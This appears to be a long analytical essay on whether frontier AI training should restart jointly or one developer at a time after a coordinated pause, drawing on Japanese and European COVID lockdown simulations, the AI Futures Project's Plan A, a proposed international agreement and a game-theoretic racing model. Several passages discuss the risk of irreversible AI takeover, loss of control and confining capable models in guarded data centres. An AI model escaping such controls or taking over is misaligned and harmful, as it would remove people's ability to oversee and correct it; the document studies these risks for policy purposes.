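# Restarting frontier AI training after a coordinated pause: together or one at a time

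## How a pause on frontier training could end

A coordinated pause on frontier AI training is an agreement among AI developers, or among states, to temporarily stop training more capable models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and only a handful of companies build them. Proponents of a pause mostly write about how to begin one and how to detect violations. Most also expect training to resume eventually, and the parties could then restart together or one at a time. How such an agreement would end has been little studied, as Finke observed in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Some people regard the lack of consensus on this question as a barrier to signing an agreement at all.

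Research outside AI gives some reason to think it matters whether developers restart together or one at a time. Economists who simulated Japan's 2020 lockdowns found that a region recovers differently when it reopens alone than when it reopens with a close trading partner. AI developers are linked by compute (chips and data centers), data, ideas and people who change jobs, rather than by supplying each other with parts, so it is an open question whether the finding applies to them.

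### What a pause stops and what it leaves running

Developers train a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, a program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the model gets better at predicting an enormous body of text. This takes weeks or months on a very large number of specialized chips. Much of the later training works by trial and error, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever led to success. Staff, and increasingly AI systems, also do capability research, running experiments to find better designs, data and methods for the next model. A pause would stop new training runs intended to surpass the current frontier, and the capability research that supports them.

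During a pause on frontier training, companies could still use finished models to answer customers' requests. This work, called inference, uses many of the same chips as training but doesn't make any model more capable. In the simplest pause proposed in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the government would require companies to use all their compute for inference for outside customers and leave any spare chips idle. Companies would keep earning money but could do no frontier training.

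Even a rule this strict would not stop all progress. The AI Futures Project expects that companies might generate training data before the pause and store it for later, and that human engineers would keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. Under a looser rule, a company could also save the logs of its customers' conversations and train on them afterwards, or pay an outside firm to produce data with its models and send it back. The group would have companies promise to do neither.

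Most people who want a pause want it so that safety research can catch up. But much of that research also makes models more capable, and an outside regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project proposes letting a company use a set share of its compute for safety work if it publishes the results and most of the code. A company that secretly did capability research with that compute would pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors.

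A ban on training does not stop chip production or data center construction. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned at gigawatt scale would take twelve. A party could therefore end a one-year pause with much more compute than it had at the start, and its rivals might have added more or less than it did.

Finke has in mind a milder measure than a pause, a cap on the compute that anyone may use to train a single model. Models would still improve under the cap, because data and algorithms would. Governments can raise the cap in steps, each triggered by a condition that the parties write into the agreement, which Finke calls a relaxation condition. A pause could end the same way, with small training runs first and large ones later, so the restart may take years and have no single date.

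### Who decides, and when

Restarting "together" can mean that the parties jointly decide to resume, or that they resume on the same date. Either can happen without the other.

| | Everyone resumes on the same date | Parties resume on different dates |
|---|---|---|
| **The parties decide together** | The agreement has a term of two years. The members vote against renewing it, and all of them start training the day it lapses. | The members agree on a sequence. One developer trains first, under inspection, and the others start three months later if nothing has gone wrong. |
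| **Each party decides alone** | One party gives notice that it will leave in four months. The others make no agreement among themselves, but each prepares and starts the same day. | One party leaves, or restarts in secret, while the others stay paused. |

The top row shows joint restarts, in which the parties settle the terms together, and the bottom row shows unilateral ones. Restarts are simultaneous in the left column and staggered in the right.

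Arguments about ending a pause tend to compare an orderly restart on a common date (top left of this table) with a defection (bottom right), which leaves out half the possibilities. An agreed sequence can serve quite different purposes. Letting one developer restart first can serve as a trial for the rest of the industry to watch. Letting a follower, meaning a party whose models are behind the leader's, restart first might be the concession needed to get it to sign.

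Developers can also restart one at a time without anyone negotiating the order. The AI Futures Project treats a full pause as a stopgap until rules that allow training are ready. Its preferred rule is a ceiling on risk, which outside assessors would apply equally to every company. Developers with better safeguards would qualify sooner, so companies would restart on different dates under the same terms.

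The bottom-left case could arise through a withdrawal clause. Finke recommends that a signatory be free to leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, roughly the time a state outside the agreement would need to build a competing data center. The signatories would write the clause together, but a signatory that invoked it would be deciding alone, so its restart would be unilateral. Its notice would also tell the others when it could restart. Rivals that would have been content to stay paused would then have four months to prepare their own runs, leading to a simultaneous restart that none of them wanted.

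### Three things a bad restart could cost

The first possible loss is the medicines, discoveries and income that would have come sooner had training resumed earlier or gone better. People who believe in the technology think this loss would be very large. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is even half right, a year's delay would lead to a great many preventable deaths.

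A party can also lose competitive position. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* gives the usual statement of the problem, which is that everyone may be safer if all slow down, but any company or country that slows alone risks commercial and strategic defeat. A party that restarts later than the others runs the same risk. Unlike forgone progress, this loss is relative. Other developers gain from it, so much of it cancels out across all the parties, but that doesn't make it smaller for the party deciding whether to stay in the agreement.

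The last is a higher risk of catastrophe, such as an AI system that its developers can no longer control, which would also harm people who were not party to the agreement. In an example from the AI Futures Project, racing at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and strict safety rules could reduce this to around 40 percent. With three frontier companies, the group equates the lower figure to a hazard of roughly 1 percent per company per month, where a hazard is the chance of a catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet. These inputs are illustrative, and the group says it is highly uncertain about the real values. Still, anyone who thinks they are within a factor of ten of the truth will care more about how a restart changes the hazard than about a quarter's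 lost revenue.

Forgone progress, competitive position and the risk of losing control of an AI system can move in opposite directions. If every developer resumes at full speed at once, nobody loses position and little progress is lost, but the risk may be at its highest. If the leader waits while a careless follower trains, the leader loses position and the world may be no safer. Economists who studied lockdowns measured only lost output and how much of it a region recovers after reopening. Their results can help estimate forgone progress, but not who ends up ahead or whether anyone loses control of an AI system.

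### Where things stood in December 2026

No coordinated pause on frontier training is on the public record. The companies that paused in 2026 each decided to do so on their own. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, OpenAI held up training of its strongest ones, and both have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively.

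Several other events of the year resembled a coordinated pause but weren't one. The US government forced delays, but to finished models, not training. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). On September 12 the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz described in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). The endorsement wasn't binding, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) rightly warned that putting it into practice would be harder. Later that month six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact on controls and audits. Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026),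 summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* did the most to put coordination on the agenda. Employees of frontier AI companies published it on July 28, 2026. An early version had 1,171 signatures, and the programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google. They believe that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They write that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down by itself, and that the tools for slowing everyone down do not exist. They therefore want the US government to support an international effort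 to develop those tools.

The letter's signatories do not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted when the letter came out. They want tools for a slowdown to be developed, but leave open whether anyone should use them. They also do not say how a slowdown would end. A week later, the AI Futures Project responded that the lack of tools was less serious than the letter implies, at least within one country, because it thought the US government could order American companies to slow down with almost no preparation. Plan A, the group's larger plan for an international slowdown, needs much more preparation.

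Company leaders have since moved away from pauses and toward limits on pace. By June, according to Axios, Anthropic had become the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. By November its chief executive was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he also insisted that the industry must slow down (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). This need not be a reversal, since one can want the mechanism to exist and hope never to use it.

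*People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show safeguards before each step up in capability, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). That is close to a relaxation condition, and it would raise the same questions about who certifies the step and whether everyone takes it at once.

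How much a staggered restart would matter depends partly on how far apart the parties already are. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of capability, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. It also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) reported that the Chinese lag might grow to as much as nine months.

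These figures are less precise than they look because developers release models in jumps, so a follower's newest model seldom scores exactly the same as any of the leader's past models. Comparing it with the leader's next higher-scoring model makes the lag too short, while using the next lower-scoring one makes it too long. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit smooth curves to the leader's and follower's scores and measure the lag between the curves.

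A lead in months also differs from the capability gap, which is the difference in what the two models can do. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. That can be true even if the lag is seven or nine months, particularly if every good model now scores near the top of the tests used. When progress speeds up, as Amodei believes it has since the summer, the same lead in months means a larger capability gap.

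If the follower keeps up its usual speed while the leader stands still, the numbers suggest that a three-month stagger could reverse the order of the American companies. The United States would keep a lead over China in a typical year and come close to losing it in a bad one. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer object to the assumption that the follower's speed would hold while the leader stood still. Some of what Chinese developers achieve comes from their own chips, talent and data, and some comes from American models and hardware. The American contribution might end if American progress stopped, so the relevant gap is the one that would exist after a slowdown, which today's lead in months does not settle.

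## What the lockdown studies found

There has been no coordinated AI pause to study, so one place to look for evidence is the spring of 2020, when regions that trade heavily with one another stopped much of their work and restarted on different dates. Japan is a convenient case because its 47 prefectures, each with its own government, closed and reopened in stages, and the credit research company Tokyo Shoko Research records which Japanese firms buy from which.

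### Simulating a million firms

Inoue, Murase and Todo (2021, *Do economic effects of the anti-COVID-19 lockdowns in different regions interact*) used these records to simulate the lockdown firm by firm. The 2016 data cover 1,668,567 firms and 5,943,073 supplier-customer links. The researchers had to drop firms without sales figures, which left 966,627 firms and 3,544,343 links. The records don't show how much money passes along each link, so the researchers estimated it from the firms' total sales and national tables of trade between industries.

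Two firms in the supply network are on average only 4.8 steps apart. Nearly half of all firms belong to a single cluster in which each one supplies every other, directly or through intermediaries. The cluster exists because goods flow in circles. A parts maker, for example, sells to a machine builder and also uses the finished machines.

The simulation runs day by day. Each firm orders inputs, makes its product, and sells it to other firms and to consumers. Its output on a given day is the smallest of three amounts:

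- what its staff and premises can produce
- what its stock of inputs allows
- what its customers have ordered

A lockdown directly lowers only capacity, and it does so for every firm in the prefecture. The researchers set each industry's cut by multiplying its exposure to the virus by the share of its workers who cannot work from home. Shops and wholesalers, where 47.5 percent of staff can work from home, lose 52.5 percent of their capacity. Farms lose 43.3 percent, and essential services such as power and transport lose little or nothing.

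From there the shock spreads to both suppliers and customers. It reaches suppliers at once, because a closed factory stops ordering parts, and the parts maker then orders less from its own suppliers. It reaches customers more slowly, because they can use their stocks, which firms aim to keep at about ten days' worth on average, or buy more from another supplier in the same industry. That supplier must have spare capacity and must be one they already buy from, since no firm in the simulation can find a new supplier or customer.

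When a prefecture reopens, its firms get their full capacity back the same day. Whether they can use it depends on firms elsewhere.

### Thirty-nine prefectures reopen

Japan's government declared a state of emergency in seven prefectures, including Tokyo and Osaka, on 7 April 2020 and extended it to all 47 on 16 April. It lifted the emergency in 39 of them on 14 May, in three more on 21 May and in the last five on 25 May.

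In the simulation, output jumped when the 39 prefectures reopened, then fell substantially a few days later. Firms in those prefectures were free to work normally, but they depended on orders and parts from greater Tokyo and greater Osaka, the country's two largest industrial clusters, which were still closed.

A closure can also hurt places that stay open. In another experiment, Inoue and colleagues shut the seven hardest-hit prefectures for 60 days and left the other 40 unrestricted. Those 40 still lost 18.6 trillion yen of output, about 3.5 percent of Japan's yearly gross domestic product (GDP). Closing all 47 for the same period cost 9.39 percent of GDP.

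The researchers got the idea from Sweden, which avoided a strict lockdown in 2020 and still expected its GDP to fall by 4.5 percent that year, about as much as in neighboring countries that had locked down. This is only anecdotal evidence, since Swedes may have stayed at home by choice.

### Two measures of recovery

To compare reopening alone with reopening in company, the researchers defined two ratios. For the first, prefecture *a* reopens while the other 46 stay closed:

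*recovery rate of a* = output that *a* regains by reopening alone ÷ output that *a* lost when every prefecture was closed

For the second, prefecture *b* reopens on the same day as *a*:

*relative recovery of a with b* = output that *a* regains when *a* and *b* reopen together ÷ output that *a* regains by reopening alone

Suppose a national lockdown costs *a* 100 billion yen. If *a* regains 57 billion by reopening alone and 63 billion by reopening with *b*, its recovery rate is 0.57 and its relative recovery is 63/57, or about 1.11. A relative recovery of 1 would mean that *b*'s reopening made no difference to *a*'s recovery.

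Relative recovery can differ between two partners. A small prefecture that sells most of its goods to Tokyo may gain a great deal when Tokyo reopens too, while Tokyo may gain little from the small prefecture's reopening.

"Together" here means on the same date. The simulation includes no negotiation, so the measure describes a simultaneous restart, whether or not it is a joint one.

### Who does well alone, and who needs company

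The prefectures that recovered best alone included Hokkaido, Shimane and Okinawa, which are all far from the industrial hubs and trade little with them. A prefecture did better alone if more of its supply links were between its own firms, and if it could replace closed suppliers elsewhere with local ones. It did worse if it sold a lot to other prefectures or if its firms were far upstream, making materials and simple parts near the start of the supply chain.

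To measure how far upstream a firm is, the researchers used a technique called Helmholtz–Hodge decomposition, which splits the flow between any two firms into two parts:

*F*ᵢⱼ = *w*ᵢⱼ(φᵢ − φⱼ) + *C*ᵢⱼ

Here *F*ᵢⱼ is the net flow from firm *i* to firm *j*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is 1 if goods flow one way between them and 2 if they flow both ways. Each firm gets a number φ, its potential, so that the first part of the flow runs "downhill" from high potential to low. Firms with a high potential are upstream and are mostly in mining, manufacturing and information technology, while shops, banks, hospitals and restaurants have a low potential. The second part, *C*ᵢⱼ, is circular, which means that as much of it flows into each firm as flows out. It measures how strongly firms are linked in loops.

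Upstream regions do badly when they reopen alone because their customers elsewhere have stopped ordering. A firm that is short of parts can use its stocks or switch suppliers, but neither makes up for lost orders. The shortfall in orders also grows as it passes from each firm to its suppliers. The researchers therefore warn regions with many small parts makers to be careful about reopening, because they may gain little output and still spread the virus.

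A region that reopens alone benefits from loops of trade among its own firms. Extra output at one firm means extra orders or supplies for the next, and so on until the effect returns to the first firm. Two regions that reopen together also benefit from loops that run between them.

The researchers calculated relative recovery for all 2,162 ordered pairs of prefectures. Relative recovery was higher when a larger share of *a*'s trade was with *b*, and it didn't matter much whether *a* was mainly the seller or the buyer. It was also higher when firms in *b* could replace *a*'s suppliers in prefectures that were still closed. Much of the pattern seems to come from pairs in which *b* is one of the ten largest regional economies, but a positive correlation remained without those pairs.

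The researchers plotted the values for each prefecture without giving averages, but the regressions in the supplement to the preprint, Inoue, Murase and Todo (2020), allow a rough guess at the size of these effects. The simplest regression for the recovery rate has a constant of 0.57, which suggests that a typical prefecture reopening alone regained a little over half of what it had lost in the national lockdown. For relative recovery, the constants lie between 1.006 and 1.024. Relative recovery rises by about 0.05 for every ten percentage points of *a*'s links that run to *b*.

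Judging by these numbers, reopening together added perhaps a couple of percent for most pairs, although a regression constant isn't an average and the preprint's simulation used somewhat different settings from the published one. Only a region that does a large part of its business with one big partner could expect about a tenth more. The researchers write in their abstract that recovery "substantially varies" with whether a region reopens alone or with a close partner. That may well be true for Tokyo's closest partners, but it seems unlikely for the average pair.

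As far as output goes, *a* does best to reopen now and hope that *b* follows, even when the relative recovery is above 1. Both halves of the ratio are gains compared with staying closed. If *b* is going to stay closed for another month, *a* still regains some output by reopening now, and it would lose that by waiting.

### How far to trust the simulation

The most obvious problem is that the simulation greatly overestimated the loss from Japan's lockdown. With the restrictions the researchers assumed, the simulated loss was 35.0 trillion yen, or 6.60 percent of yearly GDP. Their own estimate from official data on industrial activity was 7.52 trillion yen, or 1.44 percent. The assumed cuts in capacity were probably too large for a mild lockdown in which the government could only ask people to stay at home. The simulation matched the data closely once the researchers shrank every cut to 26.7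 percent of its assumed size.

This may also distort relative recovery. An exaggeration would cancel out of the ratio if it enlarged both halves by the same factor, but losses in this model don't grow in proportion to the restrictions. When the researchers doubled the restrictions in all prefectures from half strength to full strength, the national loss more than doubled, from 4.18 to 9.39 percent of GDP. In a mild lockdown, firms can more easily get what they need from suppliers with spare capacity, so they depend less on any particular region. If the researchers calculated relative recovery at full strength, as they appear to have done, it probably overstates how much Japan's prefectures needed one another. They found little change when they checked their results against a different set of restrictions, but those restrictions were even stricter.

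The simulation also covers only the short run. Real firms find new suppliers when a closure lasts, and prices rise for goods in short supply, but the simulation includes neither change. The researchers left out foreign trade for lack of data. They also assumed that firms can store services, such as accounting, the way they store steel.

They go too far in suggesting that Eastern Europe and Mexico would gain only minimally from reopening while Germany and the United States stayed closed. The prefectures in their simulation seem to have regained around half of their losses by reopening alone, and the simulation includes no international links.

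Inoue and colleagues are more careful about infection, which the model omits. They say they cannot conclude when a region should impose or lift a lockdown.

### Same length, different dates

Relative recovery has another weakness as a guide to timing. It compares how *a* does when *b* is open with how it does when *b* is closed, and *a* naturally does better when its partner is open. A test of whether timing itself matters has to keep the length of each closure fixed and change only the dates.

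The same researchers did this in a later study, *Lockdowns Require Geographic Coordination because of the Propagation of Economic Effects* (Inoue, Murase and Todo, 2022). They closed every possible pair of prefectures for four weeks each, either at the same time or one after the other. This time they used restrictions already scaled down to fit Japan's actual losses.

They expected simultaneous closures to cost less than staggered ones. Suppose a firm in Osaka buys parts from a firm in Tokyo. If both cities close in the same month, the Tokyo firm makes fewer parts, but the Osaka firm doesn't need them. If Tokyo closes in April and Osaka in May, the Osaka firm loses output twice, first from the parts shortage and then from its own lockdown.

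In the simulations too, closing Tokyo at the same time as any other prefecture cost Japan less than closing the two in turn. The saving was largest when the other prefecture was Osaka, which is a more important hub than Kanagawa, although Kanagawa is next to Tokyo and has a larger economy than Osaka. Across all pairs, the saving had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the number of supply links between the two prefectures and −0.47 with the distance between them. So for output, coordinating with trading partners matters more than coordinating with neighbors.

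An earlier version of the study, *Lockdowns need geographic coordination because of propagation of economic effects* (Inoue, Murase and Todo, 2021), found that two pairs of prefectures did slightly worse by closing together, though the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers also found that prefectures with no direct links could still save by closing together, presumably because they traded through firms in a third prefecture.

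They then simulated closing all 47 prefectures for four weeks each. When all of them closed at once, the country lost 4.69 trillion yen on average. When each prefecture began its four weeks on a random date within a three-month period, the loss was 5.11 trillion. Closing together therefore saved 0.42 trillion yen, about 8 percent of the loss and less than a tenth of a percent of yearly GDP. The size of the saving matters more than its statistical significance, which the researchers stress (p below one in ten billion), because anyone can get a tiny p-value from a simulation by running it often enough. The saving is worth having, but it is too small to justify a schedule that is much worse on other grounds.

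This study also supports the suspicion that the earlier one overstated how much regions depend on one another. With the milder restrictions, closing one prefecture for four weeks usually reduced output in each of the others by less than 1 percent. The main exception was Tokyo, followed by other big industrial prefectures such as Osaka and Aichi. The simulation placed each firm at its headquarters, which exaggerates Tokyo's importance, but the results didn't change when the researchers reran it with data on where firms have their branches.

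Inoue and colleagues describe three conditions under which their result would weaken or fail. If two regions don't trade with each other even indirectly, the timing makes no difference. If firms can easily switch to suppliers in an open region, the saving shrinks. And if the regions are so central and the closures so strict that stopping them all at once brings down the whole network, closing together could be worse than closing in turn. They compare this to how failures spread between banks in the global financial crisis. They saw no such collapse for Japan, possibly because its lockdown was mild.

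They also doubt that governments would coordinate without being pushed. They cite Acharya and colleagues, who modeled infection and trade together. That study found that countries set tariffs higher than would be best for them, as in a prisoner's dilemma, although coordination would improve both health and income.

### When the early reopener infects its neighbors

In *Assessing the impact of coordinated COVID-19 exit strategies across Europe*, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020) studied what the Japanese simulations leave out. They divided Europe into areas of 150,000 to 800,000 people and used mobile phone data from Vodafone and Google to estimate how people normally moved between these areas. By early April 2020, lockdowns had cut this movement by an estimated 65 percent on average. The researchers then simulated the spread of the virus over the following six months.

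In one set of simulations, a single country lifted its restrictions on 15 April while all the others kept theirs for another four, eight or twelve weeks. The researchers assumed that people in the country that reopened would still have 20 percent fewer contacts than before the pandemic. They dated the second epidemic to the day by which a quarter of Europe's population had caught the virus.

An early reopening by France did the most damage, bringing the second epidemic 35 days sooner than if all countries had reopened together. Half of the simulations gave a figure between 32.3 and 36.8 days. Early reopening by Italy, Germany or Poland also had a large effect. When a small or poorly connected country reopened early, the epidemic was much the same as if no country had.

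The route of spread also depended on which country reopened early. An early reopening in France set off outbreaks in large cities across the continent, while one in Germany affected neighboring countries first. *Coordinated exit strategies crucial to avoid virus second-wave in Europe*, the University of Southampton's summary of the research, concludes that closing airports might be more useful for France and limiting local travel for Germany.

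The researchers also simulated countries that alternate between lockdown and normal life. Synchronized countries all closed in the same weeks, while a random half of unsynchronized countries were closed at any time, so the virus always had somewhere to spread. With four lockdowns of three weeks each, local transmission was eliminated in 90 percent of simulations when countries synchronized and 5 percent when they didn't. With four-week lockdowns, two synchronized rounds achieved as much as four unsynchronized ones.

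That is a far larger effect than anything in the Japanese studies, because infections multiply. A region that reopens with a few cases left can soon have thousands, whereas a delayed order for machine parts does not multiply in this way. For the same reason, one region where infections keep spreading can undo everyone's work. In some simulations, the average number of people infected by each case in central Turkey stayed slightly above one even during lockdown. That was enough to maintain the threat of a second wave after the whole continent had spent twelve weeks under restrictions.

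The direction of the results is more reliable than the precise figures. The 90 percent figure applies only if nobody enters Europe from outside, so Ruktanonchai and colleagues take it to mean that cases would fall low enough for testing and contact tracing to catch new arrivals. They also think that the model overestimates spread, because it doesn't track whether individual travelers return home. With only two rounds of three-week lockdowns, the unsynchronized countries actually ended with fewer cases than the synchronized ones, but only because so many people had already caught the virus that it was running out of people to infect.

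The researchers think synchronization roughly represents countries reopening once cases have fallen far enough across the whole region, while the unsynchronized version represents each country looking only at its own cases. They also point out that an agreement needn't include every country, since a handful of well-connected ones account for most of the danger.

### Lost output and exported harm

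Inoue and colleagues cite the European study in support of their own. Both groups recommend that governments coordinate, but for nearly opposite reasons.

In the Japanese simulations, a region that reopens helps its trading partners. A relative recovery above 1 means that region *a* produces more because region *b* is open. A region that reopens before the others gains less than it would have if they had reopened together, but it doesn't reduce anyone else's output. Any harm to other regions comes from a large region staying closed, which leaves its suppliers without orders.

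In the European simulations, a country that reopens early gets the full benefit of being open, but part of the harm falls on neighbors still enduring their own lockdowns. A government that considers only its own interests will therefore reopen too soon.

An agreement to protect output would have to persuade important regions to reopen once their partners were ready, while an agreement to prevent exported harm would have to hold back whoever was most eager to reopen. A real reopening in 2020 both supported output elsewhere and exported harm, since an early French restart would have sent new orders to German factories and new infections to German cities. Neither model includes both effects, so we can't use either to determine which was larger.

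Restarting frontier AI training could also have both effects, although AI developers may compete for inputs more than they supply one another. Neither group of researchers had reason to model competitive position, because Shimane is no worse off if Hokkaido recovers faster. An AI developer may be much worse off if its rival recovers faster.

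## The case for restarting together

Advocates of a joint restart begin with the loss of competitive position, which the lockdown models leave out. When one developer resumes training, its rivals have to follow or fall behind, and most will follow whether or not they think it is safe. The first restart therefore ends the pause for everyone, so no party should be free to restart alone. The parties also need to agree on how fast to go afterwards, because a common start date alone would only postpone a race between them.

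Finke notes that at the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favored a slower pace but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. A pause would suspend the companies' race without removing the reasons for it, so they would face the same rivals when it ended.

OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic governments, not any single lab or company, should set the rules and decide the pace of AI. It leaves open whether all developers should resume on the same date, and advocates of a joint restart disagree about this. One plan has all developers resume together, and another has a single project resume while everyone else waits.

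### Plan A: everyone resumes in step

The most detailed plan for a joint restart is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, and the plan delays it to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

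The United States and China would first halt new training runs and tell each other where their AI chips are. They would then move the chips to licensed data centers, where each country's inspectors could check what the other is running. The monitoring technology for these checks would take a year or two to prepare. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips.

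Once the halt is verified, the governments negotiate rules for resuming, and training of better models begins in the early 2030s. Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still do the training, but a ceiling limits how capable their models may be. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and rate, and people everywhere get access to the resulting models.

A second pause comes in the mid-2030s, when models reach the level of the most gifted humans. Alexander thinks people could still control such models by confining them to guarded data centers, which would not work for superintelligence. During this pause, billions of copies of the models work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Development toward superintelligence resumes only after they succeed, which in the scenario happens by about 2040. Alexander admits that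 he chose this date for the sake of the story, and says he would wait until 2100 if the AI systems of the time advised it.

The AI Futures Project chose not to make the first pause much longer, partly because it expects any such treaty to break down eventually, and partly because a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips might build dangerous AI after a decade or more. If the pause is going to end anyway, an agreed restart is better than an uncoordinated rush to resume training.

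*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a response to the plan, objects that the plan has no actual decision procedures. The plan describes in detail how governments would see what chips are doing, but a deal also needs a way to make decisions. This gap is serious for a joint restart because two governments would have to agree every time the ceiling went up, and one that was content with the current level could refuse.

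### Publishing research so that nobody gains by going first

Plan A would also have all frontier developers open their research to one another and to the public. As *total research transparency would be nice* explains, everyone would be able to see anything that one AI researcher can see, such as training code or a model's design. Frontier model weights would stay private, because anyone who had them could strip out the safeguards.

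Normally, a developer that restarts a month early keeps what it learns in that month. If it has to publish, its rivals get the results without doing the work, and it may prefer to let someone else go first. In an interview by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, contrasts this with today, when AI projects hoard their secrets for competitive reasons.

Publication would not remove every advantage of an early start. A developer with more chips could still make better use of the same ideas, and one that released a product first could win customers. Plan A relies on the capability ceiling to deal with these advantages.

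Publication also helps people outside the agreement. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project announcement, one reader argued for restricting the sharing of research instead, because AI has advanced mainly through researchers sharing their insights and someone might publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to them if there were the political will. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient method, each could use it in secret.

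The AI Futures Project recommends full transparency only as part of an international deal. For a slowdown within the United States, it would require transparency only for safety research, since China would otherwise get American research without giving anything in return.

### One project resumes and everyone else waits

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a much stricter halt that might last decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban both training runs above 10²⁴ operations (somewhat less than DeepSeek's R1 model took) and research that advances toward superintelligence.

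They suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers should have a record of solving problems over many years, and experts should agree that their methods work. Controls on misuse should be strong. There should also be a globally monitored AI development project that "proceeds with due caution".

They don't say whether other developers could resume once this project existed. Finke assumes they could not and would still be bound by the original limits. That would be a staggered restart by agreement, with the rest resuming later or never. Since the project belongs to all the parties, they no longer have to compete with a rival and can spend as much time on safety as they want.

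This removes the race more completely than Plan A, where companies still compete beneath the ceiling, but it requires far more of governments. Finke thinks it might need unprecedented coordination. The project could also become powerful compared with any single member state, which gives states a reason not to create it. And if the agreement required a particular state to join before anyone could resume, that state could keep everyone paused by staying out. Finke rates the condition as easy to verify, since everyone can see whether the project exists, but poor on national sovereignty and precedent.

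### Gan's model of competing developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common rule would change. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top experts in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research throughout this period. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A developer that devotes a larger share to capability research finishes sooner but reaches each level of capability with less safety knowledge, which raises the risk of catastrophe.

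A developer's payoff has three factors:

*payoff* = (chance that nobody causes a catastrophe) × *e*^(−*rT*) × (Π*p* + *B*)

*T* is the month in which the developer finishes, and *r* is a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, which makes later payoffs count for less. *B* is what the company is worth in any case, Π is the prize for becoming the commercial leader, and *p* is the chance of winning it. Gan sets Π at three times *B*.

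The chance of winning depends on how early a developer finishes compared with the others:

*p*ₙ = *e*^(−κ*T*ₙ) ÷ (the sum of *e*^(−κ*T*) over all developers)

The number κ measures how much a head start matters. Gan uses 0.075 per month, so a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. If three developers are level, each has a one in three chance, and a year's lead over both of the others raises that to 55 percent.

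Developers who choose their own speed go faster than would be best for them as a group, for two reasons. First, finishing earlier raises a developer's chance of winning the prize only by lowering its rivals' chances, so the industry as a whole gains nothing. Second, a catastrophe destroys all three companies, whoever causes it, but each developer counts only the loss of its own company and so ignores two thirds of the damage its extra speed can do to the industry.

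Gan then asks how much a further month of delay would have to reduce the hazard, added up over the whole period, for a developer to accept it. Under a common rule the month only has to make up for the discount rate, so a reduction of 0.25 percent is enough. With *N* developers racing, and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's total value, the required reduction is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%

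That is 33 times as much. Racing developers would reject many months of delay that they would all accept under a common rule.

In the model, three racing developers each spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the best common rule for the industry, they finish in 69 months and the risk falls to 6 percent. This rule limits capability research to 0.06 percent of compute, which is nearly a pause. The developers still finish only because compute doubles every six months, so by the end 0.06 percent is more than all the compute they started with. If the rule can delay them by at most a year, they finish in 30 months and the risk is still 47 percent.

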